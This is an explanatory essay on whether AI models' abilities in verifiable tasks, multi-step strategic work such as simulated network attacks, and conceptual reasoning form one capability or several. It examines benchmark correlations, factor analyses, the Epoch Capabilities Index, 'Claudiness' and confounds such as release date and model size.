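# Whether verifiable tasks, strategic execution and conceptual reasoning are one capability or several in AI systems

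## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and commands. Developers train them on large collections of writing and then on tasks, and researchers compare the finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The models of 2026 write working software, solve hard mathematics problems and carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. People also ask them to weigh arguments in ethics, decision theory and AI policy, where there is no answer key. Researchers disagree about whether a model that is good at software and network attacks will therefore be good at weighing arguments. Part of the disagreement is verbal, because "one capability" can mean at least four things and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

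### Three tasks

A verifiable task is one whose result somebody can check quickly and reliably, usually with a program. Suppose a model has to write a function that takes a list of meetings, each with a start and an end time, and returns the smallest number of rooms that will hold them all. The examiner has a few hundred lists whose right answers she already knows. She runs the function on each list and accepts it if every answer matches, without reading the code. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that checking code by reading it is tedious, and that it becomes quick only because someone wrote good test cases beforehand.

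Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result correlates closely with quality, and the check can rank solutions from worse to better. The meeting-room problem has the first four. It lacks the fifth because a function either passes or fails, but averaging over many such problems gives a graded score.

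Strategic execution means reaching a goal through many dependent steps in an environment that reacts. It requires planning, recovery from errors and sometimes coordination among several agents. The example here is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers can safely test multi-step attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that built it, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that a full attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a human about 20 hours. The attack crosses four subnets, or separate sections of the network, and in one recent test the evaluators gave the model its initial access, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

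The older kind of cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string of text. These challenges mostly test one skill at a time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) gives their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring as reasons for building ranges. The Last Ones still fits the definition of strategic execution only in part. Its simulated machines respond to commands, but it has no active defenders, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms.

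Newcomb's problem can be used to test conceptual reasoning. A very reliable predictor has put two boxes on a table. The open box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the chooser to take both. Causal decision theory recommends the act that causes the best result, and since the money is already in place, it recommends taking both boxes. A critic objects that people who follow this advice nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who ignore it nearly always leave with $1 million. A model given this objection has to judge how badly it damages the theory. Part of that is noticing whether the theory's defender has already granted that people who take both boxes end up poorer, and argued that this is because of how the predictor hands out money, not because they chose wrongly.

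Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld, who study this kind of reasoning in AI systems, have given the definition that most of the measurements discussed here rely on. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define a conceptual question, roughly, by two properties:

1. We have no realistically accessible true answer to it, and no widely accepted method for resolving it.
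2. We can make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

The clause about method decides whether many questions count as conceptual. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but the question is not conceptual, because mathematicians agree that a proof would settle it. Whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not conceptual either, since there are accepted ways of finding out. Questions about free will and the foundations of ethics are conceptual. The requirement that argument makes progress presumably excludes matters of pure taste. Many subjects include both conceptual and other questions. In the study of voting, for example, whether a set of axioms is consistent is a mathematical question, while whether those axioms capture what people mean by a fair vote is conceptual.

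*On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026), a philosopher's essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber, illustrates how little agreement there is about method in philosophy. It says that philosophy has no list of open questions that the profession treats as important, and that when a question does come to feel significant, philosophers tend to attribute this to fashion afterwards. The essay describes mathematics as much closer to a guild.

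Grading is still possible without an answer key if the grader rates the arguments rather than their conclusions. Cooper and Oesterheld's team reports that its raters, after discussion, largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. (The team's collection of expert-rated arguments has since become the benchmark LMCA.) The team acknowledges that raters can't always avoid judging the conclusion. If a position rests entirely on the claim that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, and a critique merely denies that claim, then rating the critique requires taking a side on the problem.

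### Grading, structure and subject

These three kinds of task could be ranked by how easily their results can be checked. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comes close to doing this in *Verifiability*. He argues that a task suits current training methods when its environment is resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts can be made) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt). He says AI progresses rapidly on tasks that meet these conditions, such as mathematics and code, but lags on "strategic" work, creative work, and tasks that need common sense and context.

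The Last Ones does not fit that pattern. It is plainly both strategic and verifiable. Evaluators can restart it as often as they like. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) score an attempt by how many of 32 milestones the model has reached, which needs no human judgement. The range does worse on efficiency, since a single attempt may use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

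"Verifiable" describes how a grader arrives at the score, "strategic" the structure of the work, and "conceptual" the subject and the methods people have for dealing with it. These labels can combine freely, as a few more tasks show. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DTBench, a benchmark on the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems, has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take only the closed box. The attitude questions have no correct answers and do not count towards the score. HealthBench, one of the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues used, consists of medical conversations that a language model marks against physicians' rubrics. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, a Second Thoughts blog essay from early 2025, discusses a test proposed by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which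 an AI system has to turn $100,000 of seed capital into $1 million of profit.

| Task | Grading | Structure | Subject and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room function | Program, in seconds | Single answer | Technical, accepted method |
| The Last Ones | Program, 32 milestones | Long chain of dependent steps | Technical, accepted method |
| Objection to causal decision theory | Expert ratings | Single judgement | Conceptual |
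| DTBench question with a correct answer | Answer key | Single answer | Decision theory, but a method exists |
| HealthBench conversation | Language model with a physicians' rubric | Single answer | Medical, largely accepted method |
| $100,000 into $1 million | Accounts, after a long wait | Long chain of dependent steps | Practical, no fixed method |

The columns are not perfectly independent, because the definition of "conceptual" partly determines how a question can be graded. A question with no accessible answer cannot have an answer key. The 407 DTBench questions do have answer keys, so strictly they are not conceptual questions, although they make up a fifth of the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), the combined score that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) present in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They test whether a model can reason correctly about the parts of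 a conceptual subject that have accessible answers.

Other parts of conceptual work can also be checked automatically. ACCoRD, another component of the CRI, tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other. A model that gives "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone has made a mistake, whatever A and B are about. A model could pass every such check and still give wrong answers. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Graham Clay, 2026), a report by the system's own developers, describes a working prototype of a philosophy system that uses Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, on formalised arguments. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that the formal version captures what the philosopher meant, which is usually where the dispute lies.

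Mixing up the columns can mislead. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget among many separate attempts helped most on benchmarks where the model answers a question outright, and least where it works in an environment that keeps its state from one action to the next. This difference may well come from the structure of the tasks, but it could in principle come from how they are graded, because in their suite a program grades every task with a persistent environment and a language model grades the two tasks without one.

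A result that is easy to check can still take more than routine work to produce. The Second Thoughts essay criticized benchmarks for measuring what is easy to measure and missing abilities such as managing complexity, dynamic planning, judgement and insight. A mathematician replied in the comments that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take all of these. The objection seems right, at least for a human mathematician. A proof is among the most verifiable kinds of result, but finding one may require a great deal of judgement that no program scores.

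### Scores that go together

"One capability" can mean four things: scores on the different kinds of task correlate across models; the scores rise together over time; training on one kind of task improves performance on the others; or a model uses the same internal processes for every kind of task.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two measurements go together. Taller adults tend to be heavier, with many exceptions, so the correlation between height and weight is positive but well short of 1. It would be 1 if everyone's height and weight fell on a rising straight line, and near 0 if height were no guide to weight. Some benchmarks, such as LMCA, use a correlation as the score. Epoch AI reports LMCA results as the correlation between a model's ratings of arguments and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model that rated every argument 0.2 below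 the experts' average would still score 100, because a constant difference doesn't affect the correlation.

Now add shoe size and arm length. All four measurements will correlate with one another, and a single number, call it body size, will predict a good part of each. No one has put a tape measure to body size. A statistician infers it from the pattern in the other measurements, and a quantity of that sort is a latent variable. For AI models the simplest version looks like this:

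score of model *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's level on the latent variable, *a*ⱼ (the loading) is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and *e*ᵢⱼ is the remainder, including luck and skills specific to that test. If the scores are standardized and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. When one latent variable accounts for much of the variation across many tests, it is called a general factor.

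The claim that these abilities correlate across models would be well supported if conceptual benchmarks had high loadings on the same factor as coding and cyber benchmarks. It would fail if models near the top in coding scored in the middle on arguments, by more than measurement error allows, or if conceptual tests correlated with each other far more than the common factor predicts. Almost any two abilities will correlate in a sample that runs from very small old models to the newest and largest, so comparing models of similar date and size is a more demanding test. McFadyen and colleagues show that scores also depend on how many tokens and attempts a model gets, so a gap between two abilities may arise because the model was allowed more of them on one test than on the other.

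A high correlation between the abilities would not show whether a company that improves one of them will also improve the others. Height and weight correlate in adults, but gaining weight does not make an adult taller. A high correlation would also not show whether a single general ability produces it. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear in test scores even when no general ability exists. If people have many small independent abilities, and every test draws on a large, overlapping selection of them, the scores will all correlate. A language model's scores could easily correlate for the same reason.

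The claim that abilities rise together over time is about successive models. Cooper and colleagues report that CRI scores have increased roughly linearly since late 2024, with no signs of flattening. Cyber scores have also risen. The AI Security Institute says that two years before it evaluated Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. But scores can rise together without reflecting a single capability, just as a child's shoe size and vocabulary grow together because both depend on age. AI companies tend to change several things at once between models, including model size, data and training methods, and separate changes could improve separate abilities at the same time.

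Departures from the trend are more informative. If scores for coding and judging arguments repeatedly jumped at the same time, that would be strong evidence of a common cause. If one score stalled for several generations of models while the other kept rising, the claim would be false for that period.

Neither of these patterns guarantees the other. Every company's models might improve at both programming and judging arguments each year, while the models best at programming in any given month were no better than average at judging arguments. Or the models that were better at programming in a given month might always be better at judging arguments too, while models improved only at programming from year to year.

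### Training effects and internal processes

The question of transfer is whether training on one kind of task improves performance on another. It matters most for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward whenever an automatic check accepts the result. A controlled experiment would take two copies of a model, train only one by RLVR on code and mathematics, and then test both on conceptual questions. If the trained copy did clearly better on these questions, that would confirm transfer. If it did no better despite a large improvement in code and mathematics, that would be strong evidence against transfer, provided the conceptual test was sensitive enough to detect a moderate gain.

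Cooper and Oesterheld's 2025 results show how two abilities can correlate across models even when training on one does little to improve the other. The ranking of models on their dataset matched the models' general reputation, with newer ones mostly beating older ones from the same company and larger ones beating smaller ones. Yet "thinking", the long written reasoning that models of that period had learned mainly on tasks with checkable answers, made little difference. In ten comparisons of a model with and without thinking, the thinking version had lower error in six, higher error in three and the same error in one, and the differences were generally small relative to the margins of error. The researchers' best guess was that training on mathematics and code does not generalise to conceptual questions.

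That is suggestive, but it falls some way short of the clean experiment. In six of the ten pairs, the two versions are the same model with a setting changed. Both had the same training, so the comparison shows only whether writing out more reasoning helps. The other four pairs compare separately released versions, which is closer to the clean experiment, but those versions may also differ in other ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

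The claim about shared internal processes is the strongest of the four. The traditional evidence against such claims is a dissociation, in which one ability changes while another does not. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, who had severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could still hold a conversation and repeat a string of digits, but he formed almost no lasting memories of new events. Yet he got better each day at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he insisted each day that he had never tried it before. The operation had severely impaired his ability to remember events but not his ability to learn a movement, although both had seemed to be part of a single faculty, memory.

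A single case like this can't rule out that remembering events is simply harder than the other tasks, so that any general damage would impair it first. Neurologists therefore also look for the reverse pattern. A patient known as K.F. could repeat back only one or two digits, yet learned new material about as well as other people did. Together, the two cases make it very hard to argue that one of these kinds of memory is just a more fragile version of the other.

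Researchers can run the equivalent test on an AI model by switching off some of its internal components and seeing which abilities get worse. If the components that matter for writing code mattered about as much for judging objections, that would be evidence that the two abilities share processes. The overlap would have to be specific, because removing whatever handles English grammar would ruin both abilities and prove very little. If switching off some components hurt coding but not judging objections, and switching off others did the reverse, that would be evidence that the processes are at least partly separate.

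Scores alone cannot settle this question, because a model may reach the same answer by working a problem out or by recalling something similar. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, argues for related reasons that tests of reasoning should look for evidence of adaptive, multi-step search and not rely only on the accuracy of final answers.

Two abilities can use the same processes without training in one improving the other, and training can also transfer between abilities that use different processes. A sprinter and a marathon runner use the same legs, heart and lungs, but hard training for the marathon will not make anyone a better sprinter. A child who learns to read will get better marks in history, even though reading is a different process from judging historical evidence, because reading gives the child evidence to judge. RLVR might help conceptual reasoning in a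 similarly indirect way, for instance by teaching a model to go back over its own drafts.

The four claims also differ in what researchers need to test them. A table of published scores is enough to compute a correlation or plot a trend, but a training comparison or a test that damages the model requires a model whose internals the researcher can change.

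## How far benchmark scores follow a single factor

To see how closely scores correlate across models, Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks and calculated a rank correlation for every pair, which depends only on the order in which each benchmark puts the models. The median was 0.73. Pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories had a median of 0.68. (A later passage in Epoch's write-up swaps these two figures and counts 15 benchmarks. The swap looks like a slip, since it would make a mathematics test a better guide to coding than to more mathematics.)

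So a model's rank in mathematics predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. That leaves the questions of how much of the variation in scores a single number can explain and, if it explains most of the variation, what that number measures.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model one number. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, three quantities determine the score that a model should get:

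expected score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*ⱼ × (*C*ᵢ − *D*ⱼ)))

*C*ᵢ is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. *D*ⱼ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α*ⱼ is its slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point.

WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 in Epoch's example, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 has an expected score of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 has expected scores of 39% and 25%. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to get from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

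Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the purpose is to compare models over periods long enough for any single benchmark to become too easy. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests.

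The formula assumes a single dimension, so two models with the same ECI have the same expected score on every benchmark. It has no term for a model that is strong in coding and weak in mathematics, and its predictions for such a model will be wrong in both areas. The size of these errors, rather than the existence of the index, is evidence of whether the abilities are one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the predicted scores match the actual ones very well.

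### Principal components and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It doesn't assume in advance that the scores follow a single dimension.

Take three tests, standardise the scores so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. The total variance is 3. No test differs from the others here, so the best weights are equal. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, which makes each weight 1/√3. The variance of the weighted sum is then

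(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4. The three ones are the tests' own variances, and 0.7 appears six times because each of the three pairs counts twice. The first component accounts for 80% of the total variance, and the other two have eigenvalues of 0.3 each. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would have an eigenvalue of 1 and account for 33%.

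The share of variance explained by the first principal component depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. Ten tests that all correlate at 0.7 give 73%, while five give 76%, so short batteries look slightly more unified than long ones with the same correlations.

In a small sample, chance alone will make the first component larger than the rest. To guard against this, researchers use parallel analysis. They generate many random tables with the same number of models and tests, and keep only the components that are larger than the corresponding ones in most of the random tables. An older method, the Kaiser rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which is often too many. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) shuffled the scores of 19 models on five tests thousands of times to remove any real correlation between the tests. The second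 eigenvalue still exceeded 1.48 in 5% of the shuffled tables.

When Epoch applied principal component analysis to the data behind its index, the first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, with 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The second component was borderline in parallel analysis, and the others looked like noise.

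These are the benchmarks with the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What a model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer's desktop | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer's desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
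| VPCT | Answers questions about pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model gets a high value on this component if it does better at long practical tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general level predicts. A colleague of the post's writer recognised Claude, Anthropic's model family, from the component's weights. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch therefore named the component "Claudiness".

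This component is more relevant than the first to the question of one capability or several, because it partly separates strategic execution from mathematics. But the evidence is thin, because the component barely differs from chance and the vision tests may explain much of it. Many models also had not taken every test, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models.

### Other samples, and other numbers of factors

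Several researchers have run similar analyses on other sets of scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used results for 156 models on ten benchmarks from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used a snapshot of frontier models, the most capable of their time. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, so his main analysis covers the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks.

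Two other studies used rather different tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis (Kearns, 2025), analysed 19 sets of short reasoning puzzles that models on a public leaderboard had attempted. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks, mostly language tasks such as summarising news and answering trivia questions.

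| Analysis | Sample | Share of the first factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data behind the ECI | About half | One, and a borderline second |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | One |
| *One Capability or Many?* | Frontier snapshot | 79.4% | One |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | One |
| Kearns | Leaderboard models, 19 puzzle sets | 72% of shared variance | Five |
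| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | No single dominant factor reported | Eight |

The percentages do not all have the same denominator. Kearns's 72% is a share of the variance that the puzzle sets have in common, excluding what is specific to each set. His first eigenvalue, 11.70 for 19 sets, is equivalent to about 62% of the total variance.

Maimon and colleagues found eight factors partly because of how they chose the number. They used the Kaiser rule and required the factors to cover 85% of the variance, and they say they don't regard eight as the uniquely correct number. But their tasks were also more varied than ten benchmarks of coding, mathematics and science, and separate abilities are more likely to show up in a more varied set of tasks.

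Studies have disagreed about the number of factors from the start. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, and David Ilić found one. Ilić and Gilles Gignac then reported a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they preferred the term "artificial general achievement" to "artificial general intelligence" because the factor resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

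The scale researchers use for scores can matter as much as the choice of models. A logit transformation stretches the ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts about 18 times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. When Kearns applied it, three factors with 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance replaced his dominant factor. The thesis argues that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size, and that also accounting for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a language model) removes it. But the transformation alone had already produced nearly the same split. In *One Capability or Many?*, the same kind of transformation made the first component larger, so its effect doesn't seem to follow a general rule.

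### Whether the factor has weakened

Krakauer's main claim is that the general factor rose and then fell. On his five benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. Among later models trained to reason at length before answering, it explained 64%, though he had only four models and four benchmarks for this group. He attributes the decline to specialisation, as companies moved from a shared approach of bigger models and more data to different architectures, reasoning methods and tools.

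The samples are too small to establish this. Krakauer acknowledges that no significance test is possible with four models, and seven is not many either. If a correlation is 0.9 in one group of seven models and 0.7 in another, a difference that large would arise by chance roughly 40% of the time if the true correlation were the same in both. Saturation could also produce the fall. Once most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores are largely luck, which weakens the benchmark's correlation with others.

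Krakauer also subtracts the general factor from the scores and correlates the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one ability at the expense of others, but most of this pattern is arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, as these do, each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Positive remainders must then be offset by negative ones, so the average correlation will be near −0.25 for almost any set of models.

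The pairs that stay positive are more informative. The remaining correlation is 0.59 between MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond, and 0.53 between GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). Krakauer calls the first pair "reasoning" and the second "execution", but neither GSM8K nor HumanEval involves strategic execution. MATH and GPQA Diamond are also much harder than the other two, so the grouping could easily reflect difficulty.

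### Release date and size

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. This alone will make scores correlate. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.85 across a sample of models, and each correlates at 0.9 with release date. The correlation that remains when date is held fixed is

(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) / √((1 − 0.9²) × (1 − 0.9²)) = 0.04 / 0.19 ≈ 0.21

The shared trend over time would by itself produce a correlation of 0.81 between the two skills, which leaves only 0.04 of the overall 0.85. Dividing that 0.04 by 0.19, to adjust for how little variation in each skill remains once release date is accounted for, gives a correlation of about 0.21. Among models released in the same month, one skill would therefore be a weak predictor of the other, even though the overall correlation makes them look almost interchangeable.

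Epoch warns that its correlations depend partly on how widely the models differ in ability. One of its measures, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The results cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any sensible test would rank those two the same way. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings could more easily differ from those of other tests.

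In actual data the effect is smaller than in the example. Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on individual benchmarks. With the trend removed, all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, so a model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date tended to be unusually good at programming too. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

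Because models released at the same time can still differ greatly in size, Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. The average rank correlation between his puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from about 62% of the total variance to 49%. Parameter count doesn't reflect how much data a model was trained on, so correcting for that as well might lower the figures further.

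These corrections can remove too much. If making a model larger improves a general ability, and that ability improves every score, then holding size fixed removes some of the variation in general ability along with the confound. A correlation of 0.48 may then underestimate how much the tests have in common. The corrections do rule out the possibility that the factor consists entirely of the difference between old and new models, or between large and small ones by parameter count.

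### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch's post on Claudiness describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which raises all the scores together. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. The scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them.

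The history of AI offers examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, as one would expect in a contingent world. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text began to beat specialised systems at one language task after another, which looked much more like the deep world.

Epoch thinks that benchmark scores would look roughly the same whichever view is correct, but treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and long practical tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Developers' spending on specialised training environments also supports the contingent view. If training on one industry's tasks improved performance on everything, developers would have less need to buy environments for every industry.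 But they might also buy them because each one has wide benefits.

If the general factor depends on which abilities developers pay to improve, it would be a poor guide to the others. There is presumably much less demand for judging philosophical arguments than for software, so a model could rise far up the index without getting much better at judging those arguments.

Thomson's 1916 theory, in which many small abilities produce a general factor, provides a third explanation. If there are 1,000 independent, equally important abilities and each test draws on a random 700 of them, any two tests will share about 490. The correlation between two tests is the number of abilities they share divided by the number each uses, 490/700, or 0.7. As in the worked example above, three such tests will all correlate at 0.7 and their first component will account for 80% of the variance, even though there is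 no general ability.

Under Thomson's account, practice that strengthens the 700 abilities behind one test also strengthens most of those behind the next, so scores on the next test should rise too. In Epoch's contingent world, practice on one test should not raise scores on another. Transfer between tasks would therefore be evidence against the contingent explanation, but it would not show that there is a single general ability.

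Epoch suggests another test, which needs only scores. Researchers would choose a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't trained on, then see whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult for outsiders, who don't know what models have trained on. Epoch also suspects a selection effect, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract more attention.

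Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three tasks that neuropsychologists use with patients: completing a matrix of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tasks correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The picture version of the matrix task correlated at only 0.09 with that average, but among the six models with results on both, it correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles.

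So even tests taken from neurology mostly follow the general factor, except for one version of one test. That exception isn't enough to show a separate reasoning ability. Nearly all the models did worse with images than with text across the three tasks, and some may have failed because they misread the pictures. Each of these correlations is also very uncertain because it is based on only six or ten models.

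### Strengths and weaknesses that all models share

A correlation between benchmark scores depends on how models differ, not on what they have in common. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on judging arguments than on coding, the correlation between the two would be 1 and one factor would explain all the variance, even though every model would be much worse at judging arguments.

Adding people to the comparison can expose a shared weakness of this kind. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can represent both patterns, so a 2026 extension of the ECI rates each test-taker on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by taking actions), and older question-answering tests.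 The test-takers include nine groups of humans, from average people to committees of experts.

At the end of August 2026, the best models scored above every human group on the science axis but below the experts on the puzzle axis. This is a large gap, given that the two abilities correlate strongly across models. On agentic work, the best models were roughly level with skilled generalists. The extended index also predicted held-out scores much better than a one-dimensional version did, although part of the improvement must come from including humans in the data.

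The count of four axes depends on assumptions about the test-takers. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks are filled, and fitting the model without further assumptions produced different axes on repeated runs. So the makers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that a new release of an AI system usually improves on the one before it. With three axes the runs still disagreed, and even the final version had two solutions, which placed the human groups differently.

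### Rating tasks for what they demand

Some researchers think factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. The ADeLe Team, in an essay promoting its own method, points out that factor analysis works for humans because the structure of human abilities hardly changes from one generation to the next, whereas the population of AI models changes every few months. No factor will represent an ability that all the models in a sample have, such as writing grammatical English, or one that they all lack, because it explains none of the differences among them. The team also objects that Epoch's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

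Models could have between one and three underlying capabilities and still be jagged, meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. The essay also calls it inconsistent to believe both, but all models could be jagged in the same way, and a factor that explains 75% of the variance still allows differences among them.

The team's alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), starts from the tasks, rating how much each test question requires of the person or system answering it. Lexin Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). It rates each question on 18 dimensions, including several kinds of reasoning and metacognition, comprehension, attention and knowledge of different sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a negligible demand, to an open-ended top level of 5+. A question about the trajectory of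 a ball might get a high rating for quantitative reasoning, a moderate one for knowledge of natural science and 0 for knowledge of social science. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covered 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings.

To get a model's profile, researchers plot its success rate against the demand level on each dimension and see where the rate drops. They can then predict whether the model will succeed on a question it has never seen by comparing the question's demands with that profile. The team tested this on 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1. They measured accuracy as the chance that the prediction gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across models for questions from unseen tasks, and were only slightly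 higher for new questions from familiar tasks.

The team also used the ratings to check construct validity, the extent to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For each of 14 benchmarks, they compared the abilities the designers claimed to test with those the questions actually tested. SciBench, a set of science problems, had the most overlap, with two of the five abilities on either list appearing on both (40%). Nine of the 14 had no overlap, including one called "Reasoning" and the LSAT, the American law-school admission test.

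If a test with "reasoning" in its name mainly measures something else, its correlation with a mathematics test is weak evidence about reasoning. Several benchmarks might share a general factor because they all require the same background knowledge.

However, ADeLe can't settle how many abilities there are, because Zhou and colleagues chose its 18 dimensions in advance. They also report that demands on different dimensions correlate in the present set of questions, and that some combinations of levels are rare. When two demands nearly always occur together, it's hard to tell which of them caused a model to fail. ADeLe is also hard to apply to conceptual reasoning, because its ratings describe what a fully competent solver needs to produce a correct answer, and a conceptual question has no accessible correct answer. Researchers could perhaps use expert ratings of arguments instead of marking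 answers right or wrong, but that would be a different instrument from the one the team has tested.

### How little the batteries test

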